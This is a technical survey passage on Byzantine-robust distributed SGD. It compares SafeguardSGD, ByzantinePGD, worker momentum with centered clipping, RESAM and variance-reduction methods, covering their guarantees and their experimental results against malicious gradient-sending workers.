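In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) bound the remaining error more precisely for SGD that aggregates fresh gradients. When all workers have the same data distribution and the aggregation rule has robustness coefficient κ, they prove upper and lower bounds of order κσ²/μ. Since κ is at least b/(m − 2b), this bound is never smaller than ασ²/μ and can be much larger. For Krum with 100 workers, ten of them bad, κ is at least 1.2, while α is 0.1. The lower bound applies to the worst rule with a given κ, so an individual rule may do better.

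Ruan and colleagues also observed the effect of noise without any attack. They trained a network on MNIST with 17 honest workers that held similar data and each used one image per round. The robust rules did much worse than plain averaging when they combined fresh gradients, but nearly matched it when the workers sent momentum.

Larger batches also reduce the error. But for the error to keep falling as it would with memory, Dorfman and colleagues calculate that each worker needs a batch of order T in every round, or T² samples over T rounds. For 10,000 rounds this is 100 million samples per worker, compared with 10,000 for a method that draws one sample per round.

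### When the bad workers change

Memoryless rules have one advantage, which is that they allow the set of bad workers to change every round. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that Krum and the median rules offer a stronger guarantee than their own method in this respect.

The guarantee is stronger only in that it covers a wider range of attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a different set of workers can be bad in every round, their limit applies to all methods, including those with memory. In the example with 1,000 workers, if the attacker picks the 60 bad workers afresh at random each round, every worker sends x − 10 about ten times over 1,000 rounds. This is exactly what would happen if all were honest, so the records contain no evidence of the attack. No method can fully converge in this setting, and a good memoryless rule may be close to the best possible.

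Methods with memory differ in how far back they look. Dorfman and colleagues compare the length of history that each uses. For T = 10,000, with constants and logarithms dropped, their formulas give the following:

| Method | Rounds of history | Noise in the average over that history, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless rule | 1 | 1 |
| Worker momentum | 100 | 0.1 |
| SafeguardSGD | 316 | 0.06 |
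| ByzantineSGD | 10,000 | 0.01 |

A longer history exposes smaller biases, but a single change in which workers are bad can make more of it misleading. Occasional changes are less damaging than changes in every round. Dorfman and colleagues designed a method that converges at nearly the usual rate if the set of bad workers changes in at most about √T of the T rounds, or 100 rounds out of 10,000.

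## SafeguardSGD, which detects bad workers in non-convex problems

ByzantineSGD limits the total error a worker can add over a run, but not how quickly the worker adds it. In the earlier example with 10,000 rounds, a worker could behave honestly for most of the run and then add an error of 3V per round for 580 rounds before reaching the limit of about 1,740V. This does little harm in a convex problem, because the guarantee is for the average of all the points visited and the server keeps the model inside a ball around its starting point. Neural networks have no such protection, and a few hundred bad rounds can move the weights to a region from which training never recovers.

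Allen-Zhu and colleagues built an attack that exploits this. The attacker first runs ordinary SGD to measure how far an honest worker's summed gradients drift over a full run. The bad workers then drift by that full amount within five consecutive epochs (passes over the training data) and behave honestly the rest of the time. In the test, on a ten-class image classifier, four of the ten workers multiplied their gradients by −5. The average of six normal gradients and four of these is about −1.4 times the true gradient, so the server's updates increase the loss faster than normal updates would reduce it.

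| Start of the attack | Result under ByzantineSGD |
|---|---|
| Up to epoch 75 | The weights diverge within one epoch |
| Epochs 80 to 115, after the first cut in the learning rate | Accuracy falls to 10%, the same as guessing, within one epoch, and training diverges completely within three |
| Epochs 120 to 155, after the second cut | Accuracy falls to 11% within two epochs and never recovers above 40% |

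The server can't prevent this by lowering the limit, because it would also expel honest workers, who drift just as far over a full run. The check on single gradients may not help either. When noise dominates, a gradient multiplied by −5 is about five typical errors away from the true one, and the check allows 4V. The attack therefore passes if V is at least about a quarter larger than the typical error, and V has to cover the largest honest error of the run.

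### Shorter windows

The remedy is to limit each worker's drift over a shorter window. But a shorter window also lets a patient attacker add more error in total, because the allowance starts afresh with each window. For a run of 10,000 rounds, without constants and logarithms, the trade-off looks like this:

| Window, in rounds | Error allowed within one window | Error allowed over the whole run |
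|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100V | 100V |
| 1,000 | 32V | 320V |
| 100 | 10V | 1,000V |

SafeguardSGD, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues proposed, uses a short window of T_0 rounds and a long window of T_1 rounds. For each worker i, the server keeps the sum B_i of the worker's gradients in the current short window and the sum A_i in the current long window. Both are vectors, whereas A_i in ByzantineSGD was a single number. The server divides each gradient by the number of remaining workers before adding it, so the sums measure how much the worker has influenced the average.

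A round runs as follows:

1. The server broadcasts x_t, and each remaining worker returns a gradient.
2. The server adds the gradients to A_i and B_i. If a new window has just begun, it first resets the corresponding sums to zero.
3. It finds a vector median of the A_i, with a fixed threshold as the radius, and a vector median of the B_i with a smaller threshold.
4. It marks every worker whose A_i or B_i is more than twice the threshold from its median. These workers take no part from the next round on.
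5. It averages the gradients received in this round, adds a random Gaussian vector ξ_t and takes a step: x_{t+1} = x_t − η(average + ξ_t).

The algorithm has no check for a very large error in a single round. Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume that every gradient, even one from a bad worker, lies within a distance V of the true gradient, and note that an additional check could easily catch any that don't.

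For a window of W rounds, the threshold is 8V√(W·C)/m, where C = log(16mW/δ) and δ is again the probability of failure. (The lemma that sets the threshold omits the 1/m, but the proof includes it.) The threshold follows from Pinelis's inequality, as in ByzantineSGD, except that each term in an honest worker's sum can now err by up to 2V/m, because at least half of the workers always remain. Apart from its last gradient, the sum of a bad worker that is not expelled can be at most 28V√(W·C)/m from the sum a noiseless worker would have accumulated. Together, the bad workers can therefore add an error of about 28αV√(W·C) per window.

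These constants are too large for practical use. With ten workers and δ = 0.01, a worker that is off by V in the same direction in every round crosses the limit only if the window is longer than about 4,600 rounds. The experiments used shorter windows and a different rule for the thresholds.

### Descent over the short window

Let e_t be the error of the server's average gradient in round t, including both honest noise and the bad workers' contributions. If the step size η is small, one step lowers f by about

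η‖∇f(x_t)‖² + η⟨∇f(x_t), e_t⟩.

Noise from honest workers makes the inner product zero on average, but bad workers can make it negative in every round by pointing their errors against the true gradient. The server can't track the inner product directly because it doesn't know the true gradient.

Bulusu, Khanduri and colleagues (2020) solved this problem in *On Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent for Nonconvex Functions in the Presence of Byzantines* by assuming that the server knows one worker to be honest. According to Allen-Zhu and colleagues, that worker's gradient, which is correct on average, can stand in for the true one. The filter otherwise resembles ByzantineSGD's and guarantees a small gradient but not a local minimum. The assumption is reasonable if the operator owns one of the machines, but not if the network is made up entirely of strangers' phones.

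SafeguardSGD doesn't need a trusted worker because the gradient can't change much within a short window, and the way it does change depends on how far the model has moved. Suppose for illustration that the gradient equals the model's displacement from where the window began, and that only the errors move the model. Then ∇f(x_t) = −η(e_1 + … + e_{t−1}), and adding up the inner products over the window gives

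Σ_t ⟨∇f(x_t), e_t⟩ = −(η/2)·(‖Σ_t e_t‖² − Σ_t ‖e_t‖²) ≥ −(η/2)·‖Σ_t e_t‖².

The damage therefore depends on the length of the summed error, and the check on B_i limits the bad workers' share of that sum. For a general f, the proof approximates changes in the gradient with the matrix of second derivatives at the start of the window. The approximation works for windows of about 1/η rounds, but over a longer window the gradient could change too much for it to hold.

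The resulting lemma says that over a short window f falls by at least about

0.7η · Σ_t (‖∇f(x_t)‖² − η(α² + 1/m)),

with V = 1 and constants and logarithms left out. If the server sets η to about ε²/(α² + 1/m), each round in which the gradient is clearly longer than ε lowers f by an amount of order ε⁴/(α² + 1/m). Since f can't fall below its minimum, the number of such rounds is at most of order

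(f(x_1) − min f)·(α² + 1/m)/ε⁴.

An operator who only wants a small gradient can stop here. For this goal, SafeguardSGD needs just the short window and no added noise.

### Escape over the long window

A point with a small gradient may still be a saddle point. Suppose f curves downward in some direction with second derivative −√ε. Each step then multiplies the model's displacement in that direction by 1 + η√ε, so a tiny displacement takes on the order of 1/(η√ε) rounds to become large. With ε = 0.01, this is ten times the length of the short window. Meanwhile, bad workers can keep pushing the model back towards the saddle point.

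The random vectors ξ_t prevent this. Their variance in each coordinate is of order α² + 1/m, which makes the random push in the escape direction stronger than the push undetected bad workers can accumulate over the long window. To prove this, Allen-Zhu and colleagues compare two imaginary runs that start at the same saddle point and receive the same random vectors, except that the component in the escape direction has opposite signs in the two runs. The gap between the runs grows exponentially, and bad workers that stay within the limits can't close more than half of it. With probability 98%, at least one run therefore moves a distance of order √ε within the long window. Both runs are equally likely, so the actual run escapes with probability almost one half.

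Moving that far lowers f by an amount of order ε^{1.5}, apart from a small error term. So only a limited number of long windows can start at such saddle points.

The server needs to check both windows. When ε = 0.01, the long window contains ten short ones. If the server checked only the short windows, a bad worker could push in the same direction in all ten and accumulate √10, or about 3.2, times the error that the check on A_i allows. If the server checked only the long window, the worker could accumulate all the error allowed there within a single short window. The damage in the descent argument grows with the square of the summed error, so the damage in that short window would be ten times what the short-window check allows.

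The added noise makes training slower. A Gaussian vector with d coordinates has a squared length proportional to d, so the server must take steps that are d times smaller to keep the noise from spoiling the descent. The number of rounds becomes

T = Õ(d·(α² + 1/m)·(f(x_1) − min f)/ε⁴).

The theorem guarantees that at least a constant fraction of the points visited (about a quarter, according to the proof) are approximate local minima, but it gives no way to tell which ones. In practice, Allen-Zhu and colleagues leave out the Gaussian noise and rely on the natural noise of SGD to escape saddle points, as is common in deep learning.

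### The cost of the guarantee

The factor α² + 1/m also multiplies 1/ε² in ByzantineSGD's bound. With ε = 0.01, V = 1 and a starting objective value 1 above the minimum, the rounds needed to reach a small gradient, ignoring constants and logarithms, are as follows.

| Setting | Rounds |
|---|---|
| One honest machine alone | 100 million |
| 100 workers, α = 0 | 1 million |
| 100 workers, α = 0.1 | 2 million |
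| 100 workers, α = 0.3 | 10 million |

When there are no bad workers, the bound for approximate local minima matches the best known bound for SGD under the same assumptions about f. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that the α² term is unavoidable in convex problems, but they don't prove that its 1/ε⁴ dependence is optimal in non-convex problems. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* proves a lower bound of order α²/ε² + d/(ε²m) samples per worker, which leaves a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds.

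The server does work of order md per round, like plain averaging, but it must store two extra model-sized vectors for each worker.

A method with stronger assumptions can be faster. *Byzantine Resilient Non-Convex SVRG with Distributed Batch Gradient Computations* (Khanduri, Bulusu and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm in which each worker occasionally averages the gradients of a large batch of B samples, and the server combines these averages into an accurate gradient. Between batches, the server alone takes many steps that each take little computation. For each step, it draws one sample of its own, computes how much that sample's gradient has changed since the last batch, and corrects the accurate gradient by this amount.

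The filter of Khanduri and colleagues relies on large batches instead of the running sums used by SafeguardSGD. It finds a vector median of the batch gradients, with a radius of order V/√B, and ignores workers more than twice that radius from the median for the current batch only. To reach a gradient norm of ε, each worker computes Õ((m^{−2/3} + α^{4/3})/ε^{10/3}) gradients. With 100 workers, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 430,000, compared with 2 million for SafeguardSGD. However, the server needs trustworthy data and must compute about as many gradients as a worker. The loss on every sample must also be smooth, while SafeguardSGD requires only the average loss to be smooth.

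### ByzantinePGD and fake minima

*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, by the four researchers who had analysed the coordinate-wise median, uses a different method to find local minima. Its algorithm, ByzantinePGD, relies on robust aggregation and keeps no records of individual workers. It requires only that the aggregate always be within some distance Δ of the true gradient.

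An error of this size can do much more harm in a non-convex problem than in a convex one. Take f(x) = (x² − 1)²/4, which has minima at −1 and +1 and a peak at 0. Its gradient, x³ − x, is no larger than Δ when x is between −Δ and Δ. Bad workers who can shift the aggregate by Δ can therefore cancel the gradient in this region and keep the model there permanently, creating a fake minimum next to the peak. If f is instead the convex function (x − 1)², the same workers can only keep it on the order of Δ above its minimum.

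SGD usually leaves a saddle point by moving the model a short random distance and continuing the descent. Bad workers can prevent this too. Near the saddle point of f(x, y) = ½x² − ½λy², they can cancel the downhill part of the gradient as long as y is within Δ/λ of zero. If the server moves the model to a random point in a disc of radius Δ/λ around the saddle point, the model never escapes. With twice that radius it still gets stuck 61% of the time, and with ten times the radius, 13%.

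ByzantinePGD therefore uses larger moves and repeats them:

1. Each worker computes the gradient on all its local data. The server combines the gradients with a robust rule and takes ordinary steps until the aggregate is no longer than 3Δ.
2. The server moves the model to a random point within a radius of order Δ^{3/5} and runs a limited number of steps from there.
3. If the model travels further than a distance of order Δ^{2/5}, the server concludes that it was at a saddle point and resumes step 1 from the new position.
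4. Otherwise it returns to the old position and tries another random move. After several failures it outputs that position.

The server judges success by distance rather than by the value of f, so bad workers can't mislead it with false loss values. After Õ(1/Δ²) rounds, the output has a gradient norm of at most 4Δ and a Hessian with no eigenvalue below about −Δ^{2/5}, ignoring the dependence on d. The gradient bound is optimal up to a constant. The eigenvalue bound could perhaps be improved somewhat, but no method that relies on such inexact gradients can guarantee a smallest eigenvalue above −½√Δ.

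The size of Δ depends on the aggregation rule. Iterative filtering, which removes outliers along directions of unusual spread, copes best with many parameters, but its guarantee requires α to be at most one quarter. Setting Δ to about ε gives these costs, again without constants and logarithms:

| Method | Samples per worker | Gradient computations per worker | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeguardSGD | d(α² + 1/m)/ε⁴ | the same | the same |
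| ByzantinePGD, median | α²d/ε² + d²/(ε²m) + √d/ε | samples × 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| ByzantinePGD, trimmed mean | d²(α² + 1/m)/ε² | samples × 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| ByzantinePGD, iterative filtering | α/ε² + d/(ε²m) | samples × 1/ε² | 1/ε² |

Allen-Zhu and colleagues compare the methods by the number of gradient computations, and SafeguardSGD needs fewer than ByzantinePGD with the median or the trimmed mean. ByzantinePGD often needs far fewer samples and rounds because its workers reuse their data. An operator with slow connections might reasonably prefer ByzantinePGD for a small model.

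ByzantinePGD's guarantee about saddle points becomes very weak for large models. Once the number of parameters, d, is taken into account, it only excludes eigenvalues below about −(ε²d)^{1/5}. For a million parameters and ε = 0.01, this threshold is −2.5, which excludes nothing because the comparison uses units in which no eigenvalue can be below −1. SafeguardSGD's bound for the same ε is −0.1, regardless of d. Allen-Zhu and colleagues calculate that matching SafeguardSGD's bound with iterative filtering would take αd²/ε⁵ + d³/(ε⁵m) gradient computations.

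### Experiments on image recognition

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They used ten workers, four of them Byzantine. Each worker computed its gradient on ten images per round, so an epoch took 500 rounds. Training ran for 140 epochs. They ran each combination of attack and defence with three initial learning rates and reported the best of the three accuracies.

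The short window covered one epoch and the long window covered six. To set the threshold, the server finds the distance from each worker's sum to the sixth-closest sum, counting the worker's own. The worker with the smallest such distance, S, becomes the median. The server then expels every worker whose sum is at least 1.5 × max(S, 5) from the median's. This method needs no trial run, unlike the one in the first version of the paper, which took 20 epochs to set the thresholds. It compares every pair of sums, so the server's work rises to order m²d, which isn't a problem with ten workers.

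The bad workers used five kinds of attack. In the variance attack, which Baruch and colleagues had proposed, they shifted their gradients by 0.3 standard deviations to stay within the noise of the honest workers' gradients. In the other four, they reversed the sign of their gradients, trained on false labels, sent gradients that were 1,000 rounds old, or sent reversed gradients scaled down to 0.6 or 0.7 of their length. Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed the last attack specifically to hurt SafeguardSGD.

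Training on the honest gradients alone gave 91.7% on CIFAR-10. The table shows the accuracy of each defence in per cent. Zeno, a method by Xie and colleagues, tests gradients on a few samples held by the server.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Krum | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 91.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 33.4 |
| Reversed sign | 92.1 | 22.0 | 59.7 | 57.0 | 22.4 |
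| False labels | 92.4 | 31.9 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 91.7 |
| Old gradients | 91.4 | 29.4 | 74.4 | 61.8 | 77.3 |
| Tailored, 0.6 | 89.3 | 21.4 | 23.1 | 12.5 | 74.5 |
| Tailored, 0.7 | 92.1 | 21.6 | 20.0 | 15.2 | 33.4 |

The variance attack gives the clearest evidence that records help. After 100 rounds, the sums of any two honest workers were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart, while a bad worker's sum was at least 12.5 from any honest worker's. SafeguardSGD caught all four bad workers within 150 rounds, less than a third of an epoch. When bad workers behaved honestly for half an epoch before starting the same attack, their distance from the median at first grew like √t and then linearly, as the theory predicts. The outcome was similar in a test with 50 workers, 24 of them bad and shifting by about 1.5 standard deviations.

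In the tailored attack, bad workers can slow training without crossing the detection limits. At a scale of 0.6, SafeguardSGD caught no bad workers. The average of six honest gradients and four bad ones, each −0.6 times the true gradient, is 0.36 times the true gradient, so the model still moved in the right direction but in much smaller steps. At 0.7, SafeguardSGD with two windows caught between one and four bad workers in each run, and accuracy recovered.

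The tailored attack did more damage on CIFAR-100, which is a harder dataset. Training on honest gradients alone reached 68.0% accuracy, while SafeguardSGD fell to 60.0% at an attack scale of 0.6. At a scale of 0.7, it reached 64.9% with two windows and 59.8% with a single window of three epochs, because two windows caught two bad workers in every run and the single window usually caught none. The second window made a clear difference only against this attack. Under the variance attack, SafeguardSGD stayed at 68.0%, while the other defences fell to between 5% and 11%.

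### What the baselines imply

Plain averaging did better than several of the defences. When four of the ten workers reversed the sign of their gradients, averaging reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 59.7% for the geometric median and 57.0% for Krum. Krum can tolerate at most three bad workers out of ten, but even with three it reached only 70.9%. On CIFAR-100, averaging reached 38.3%, while the geometric median and Krum reached about 10% and 11%. Six normal gradients and four reversed ones average to a fifth of the true gradient, so the model can still learn, but slowly.

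The large differences in the table are therefore partly due to weak baselines. SafeguardSGD also caught no bad workers when they used false labels or old gradients, so in those two tests and in the tailored attack at 0.6 it was the same as plain averaging. Its lead in these three rows shows how much accuracy the other rules lost by discarding or distorting honest gradients. Only the remaining three rows test detection, and they would be more informative if Allen-Zhu and colleagues had reported plain averaging for all of them.

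The setup also put the aggregation rules at a disadvantage. Krum outputs a single worker's vector, and the geometric median did too in this comparison because Allen-Zhu and colleagues restricted it to the ten vectors received. Each step with these rules therefore used ten images instead of 60 or more. The coordinate-wise median reached only 32% accuracy under the false-label attack, which didn't harm plain averaging, so much of its lost accuracy was probably due to noisy gradients rather than the attackers. The comparison didn't include Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, which average several workers' values.

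SafeguardSGD's result against the variance attack still stands. It identified every bad worker and lost no accuracy. But the experiments don't show that it would beat a well-chosen aggregation rule with larger batches by 60 or 70 percentage points.

### Resetting the list of expelled workers

Permanent expulsion wastes the data of a worker that has recovered from a fault. SafeguardSGD can avoid this by readmitting all workers at the start of each long window. The guarantee still holds, for the same reason it does when ByzantineSGD readmits all workers between epochs in strongly convex problems.

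In the experiments, the server readmitted all workers every six epochs, or every three with a single window, and accuracy remained good under the variance attack. Bad workers take part in about 5% of the rounds with two windows and 10% with one, if the server needs about 150 rounds to catch them again after each reset. A machine that fails for ten epochs and then recovers can contribute its data again within six epochs of recovering. Resets also let the method handle good and bad workers exchanging identities every six epochs, which it could not do if expulsion were permanent. Karimireddy and colleagues object that the results then depend on the window length.

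Resets don't help if the bad workers change faster than the window. With ten workers, four could be bad in the first half of a window and four others in the second half, leaving only two with clean sums. The median would then be an unreliable reference. Dorfman and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness in worker momentum, which also has a limited memory. In their test, only one of three workers was bad at any time, but another worker turned bad before the previous one's running average had recovered. All three averages stayed biased, and training settled on a worse solution.

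## Worker momentum and centered clipping, which put memory into aggregation

SafeguardSGD uses its memory to decide which workers to expel. Karimireddy and colleagues instead have each worker send a running average of its own gradients, and the server combines the m averages with a robust rule. The server never expels anyone, so it can't lose an honest worker by mistake, but every bad worker stays for the whole run.

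### What averaging does to noise and bias

In each round, worker i computes a gradient g_i, updates its running average h_i and sends the result:

h_i ← (1 − β)·g_i + β·h_i

The momentum parameter β lies between 0 and 1. A gradient that is k rounds old has weight (1 − β)·β^k, so the momentum average covers about the last 1/(1 − β) rounds. If each gradient has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the average's error has standard deviation σ·√((1 − β)/(1 + β)). A steady bias doesn't shrink, because the weights add up to one. The table shows this for a bias of 0.3σ, the size that SafeguardSGD detected in its experiments.

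| β | Rounds averaged, about | Honest noise | Steady bias | Bias divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1σ | 0.3σ | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.23σ | 0.3σ | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.07σ | 0.3σ | 4.2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.02σ | 0.3σ | 13 |

A bad worker can send any vector in place of its momentum, so the protection comes entirely from the honest workers. Averaging their gradients over rounds brings their vectors closer together, and a bad vector must then be close to them too if it is to pass as honest. An attacker who shifts its vectors by one standard deviation of the honest ones can add an error of σ per round when β is 0, but only 0.07σ when β is 0.99.

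Momentum has to be applied at the workers, before the server aggregates their vectors. If the server uses a median or Krum, applying momentum afterwards cannot remove the bias. The order would make no difference if the server took a plain average, because averaging over time and averaging over workers can be done in either order.

The drawback of momentum is that it relies on old gradients. With β = 0.99, their mean age is 99 rounds, and the model has moved since the workers computed them, so the server must take small steps. Karimireddy and colleagues set 1 − β to 8Lη, where η is the step size and L limits how fast the gradient changes as the model moves. The average then covers about 1/(8Lη) rounds, in which the model moves by about an eighth of the gradient's length divided by L. The gradient therefore changes by at most about an eighth of its length.

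El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault had independently found that worker momentum helps, in work they first posted in February 2020 and published as *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021). They tested it with two attacks and six defences in 736 configurations, each with five random seeds. Whenever an attack had reduced accuracy by at least 20%, worker momentum recovered some of the loss, and in more than 60% of these cases it recovered at least 20%.

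El Mhamdi and colleagues describe the effect differently, as an increase in variance but a reduction in its ratio to the gradient's length. The two descriptions agree, because the usual form of momentum leaves out the factor 1 − β and adds up gradients with decaying weights. With β = 0.9, this makes the noise 2.3 times as large but a steady gradient ten times as long. Krum's guarantee depends on the ratio. When ten of 100 workers are bad, it needs the true gradient to be about 21 times as long as one worker's typical error. With β = 0.99 and a gradient that hardly changes over the averaging period, the true gradient would need to be only 1.5 times as long as the error of a single fresh gradient.

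### Centered clipping

The server can combine the running averages with any suitable robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues propose a new one, centered clipping, which starts from a guess v and limits how far each worker can pull it:

v ← v + (1/m)·Σ_i (h_i − v)·min(1, τ/‖h_i − v‖)

The server starts from a guess v, which is the aggregate of the previous round. With momentum this is usually a good guess, because the workers' running averages change little from one round to the next. A worker's difference from v counts in full if its length is at most the clipping radius τ. The server shortens longer differences to length τ and keeps their direction.

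We reuse the six numbers from the Krum example: 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6 from honest workers and 10 from a Byzantine one. We assume that the previous aggregate was 0.9 and τ is 0.5.

| Number sent | Difference from 0.9 | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 (Byzantine) | 9.1 | 0.5 |

The clipped differences average 0.25, so the new aggregate is 1.15, close to the honest average of 1.14. This is partly luck, since the guess was too low and the Byzantine worker pulled upwards. But whatever that worker sends, the result stays between 0.98 and 1.15.

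The server can repeat the step with the new v. In this example, further passes move v toward 1.25, where the pulls balance. That is slightly worse than the result of one pass. Repeating the step helps when the initial guess is poor. Starting from 0, for example, v reaches only 0.5 after one pass but 1.17 after three.

The radius τ determines how closely centered clipping resembles older rules. If τ is very large, nothing is clipped and one pass gives the plain average, 2.62 in the example. If τ is very small, every worker has the same influence regardless of distance, and repeated passes approach the geometric median. At values in between, honest vectors that lie far out still contribute, which is why centered clipping worked on the unbalanced digits where Krum and the medians failed.

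One pass takes on the order of md operations, like plain averaging, and compares no pairs of vectors.

### The guarantee and its constants

Suppose that the squared distance between two honest vectors is at most ρ² on average, and that α is at most 0.1. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that after l passes the expected squared distance from v to the honest average is at most

3·(9.7α)^l · (initial squared distance) + 4,000·αρ².

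α is limited because each pass multiplies the first term by 9.7α, which must be below one for the passes to help. At α = 0.05 a pass halves the term, while at α = 0.1 it removes only 3%. If the starting guess is already within about ρ of the honest average, one pass is enough.

The second term has the best possible dependence on α and ρ, but its constant of 4,000 is too large to give a useful numerical bound. With 10% bad workers the bound is 400ρ², while a server that used one honest worker's vector would have an error of at most ρ². The bound that Bareilles and colleagues proved for Krum is about 3.3ρ² in the same case. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants and expected that a more careful analysis could reduce the 4,000 and raise the limit on α.

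They then prove a result for worker momentum with any rule whose squared error is at most a constant times αρ². If the variance of honest gradients is at most σ², then after T rounds the average of the expected squared gradient norms is of order

√(σ²·(1/m + α)/T).

The objective may be non-convex, but there must be a limit on how fast its gradient changes. When α is zero, this is the optimal convergence rate for SGD with m workers. The α term does not shrink as m grows. The theorem also uses smaller steps and longer averages when more workers are bad. If the rule's constant is 1, going from no bad workers to ten out of 100 divides the step size by about 2.4.

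With the constant of 4,000, the guarantee does not give a useful bound for runs of practical length. For 100 workers, ten of them bad, with σ, L and the initial gap in f all equal to 1, the formula without constants gives 11 million rounds to reach a gradient norm of 0.01, while the published theorem gives on the order of 10^16.

### Tests with 25 workers

Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with 25 workers, each using 32 images per round. They compared centered clipping with Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and an approximate geometric median. The bad workers used four attacks: false labels, flipped bits, the small shifts of Baruch and colleagues, and the reversed gradients of Xie and colleagues. Momentum of 0.9 or 0.99 generally improved every rule, most clearly against the last two attacks. Centered clipping did best in almost all tests,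 and against those two attacks it did nearly as well as training without attackers.

The paper gives two different numbers of bad workers. In the main text, 11 workers sent reversed gradients and five carried out each of the other attacks, while the appendix gives 11 for every attack. The appendix is probably correct, at least for the small shifts, because it reports a shift of 1.06 standard deviations, the value the attack's formula gives for 11 bad workers out of 25. With five, the shift would be only 0.25. Either number is far above the 10% that the proof for centered clipping allows, so the experiments show robustness well beyond the theory, though each used only two random seeds.

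Centered clipping still needs momentum. Without momentum, it lost a lot of accuracy to the small shifts, as all the other rules did. It stores the previous aggregate but nothing about individual workers, so the limit on methods that ignore worker identities still applies.

The clipping radius seemed to matter little. In a test without momentum, accuracy was stable for radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 and for one, three or five passes, and most of the experiments used a radius of 100 and a single pass. But this stability may be weaker evidence about clipping than it appears, because a radius of 1,000 probably leaves every gradient on 32 images untouched. Allen-Zhu and colleagues, who trained the same network on the same data, report that the gradient on 500 images has a length of at most 5 at the start of training, though gradients on 32 images are noisier. With a radius that large, the server computes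 a plain average that is protected only against enormous vectors. Plain averaging was also the best of the rules that Baruch and colleagues tested against small shifts on CIFAR-10, so some of centered clipping's success may come from clipping rarely.

### Momentum with other rules

Centered clipping needs a reasonable starting guess and a radius proportional to the honest workers' noise, which the operator may not know. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* calls both requirements impractical and the limit on α clearly suboptimal. Its alternative, RESAM, combines worker momentum with older aggregation rules and works for any α below one half.

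RESAM requires that, for every group of m − b vectors, the distance between the aggregation rule's output and the group's average be at most λ times the group's diameter, the largest distance between two of its members. The trimmed mean, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and a variant of Krum meet this condition. The proof relies on the honest workers' running averages moving closer together as training proceeds. A larger β speeds this up but makes the averages more out of date, so the proof accounts for both effects and uses a β that balances them.

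This more general guarantee is weaker, with λ²·(m − b) in place of α. For 100 workers, ten of them bad, α is 0.1, while the new term is about 4 for minimum diameter averaging, the best rule the paper considers, and in the hundreds for the Krum variant and the geometric median. Minimum diameter averaging takes the mean of the group of m − b vectors with the smallest diameter, and a direct search for that group would have to examine 17 trillion groups of 90. Later work recovered the better rate. Dorfman and colleagues point out that the coordinate-wise median achieves an error coefficient of order α if the server first averages each vector with its nearest neighbours.

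The simple rules did well in experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, which included four attacks and six values of β over 7,560 runs. With five bad workers and β = 0.99, the rules that meet RESAM's condition reached about the same accuracy as training without an attack. Without momentum, the small-shift attack of Baruch and colleagues did serious damage. Momentum alone was not enough, since comparative gradient elimination, a rule that fails the condition, did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without it.

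Centered clipping performed inconsistently in these tests. Momentum of 0.99 protected it against small shifts but badly reduced its accuracy when bad workers used false labels. It performed well with momentum of 0.9. These results are hard to reconcile with the stability that Karimireddy and colleagues found, though they varied the radius without momentum, and the two groups used different networks and radii.

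Researchers still build on the combination. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) aggregates the workers' momenta robustly and passes the result to Muon, an optimizer that orthogonalizes the update for each weight matrix.

### Variance reduction, another way to shrink the noise

Momentum becomes inaccurate because old gradients belong to old versions of the model. Momentum-based variance reduction corrects for this. Each worker evaluates its latest sample at both the current model x_t and the previous one x_{t−1}, and adds the difference to its running average before updating it:

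h_i ← (1 − β)·g_i(x_t) + β·(h_i + g_i(x_t) − g_i(x_{t−1}))

The term g_i(x_t) − g_i(x_{t−1}) estimates how much the gradient changed in the last step. Because both gradients use the same sample, most of their noise cancels. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient norm then falls as T^{−2/3} instead of T^{−1/2}. With all other quantities set to 1, reaching a gradient norm of ε takes about √(α + 1/m)/ε³ rounds. For the example with 100 workers, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 330,000 rounds with two gradients each, compared with 11 million rounds for ordinary momentum. The method needs the stronger assumption that the gradients of individual samples change smoothly on average, not only the gradient of f.

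Other methods use the fact that a worker often has a fixed set of local data. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (2024) names SAGA and VR-MARINA as base methods that researchers have combined with robust aggregation. In Byrd-SAGA, a worker stores the last gradient it computed for each of its samples and uses the stored values to correct each new gradient. In Byz-VR-MARINA, workers occasionally compute the gradient on all their data and otherwise send only estimates of how it has changed. In both methods, sampling noise can fall to almost nothing near a solution, which makes it harder for bad workers to disguise harmful updates as noise.

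These two methods guarantee progress on the fixed dataset, but Dorfman and colleagues note that work of this kind gives no guarantee about the loss on new data. The full gradients also take a lot of computation when the dataset is large. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) avoids them by applying momentum twice, and its method converges at a rate comparable to that of ordinary SGD with momentum.

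### Rounds compared with SafeguardSGD

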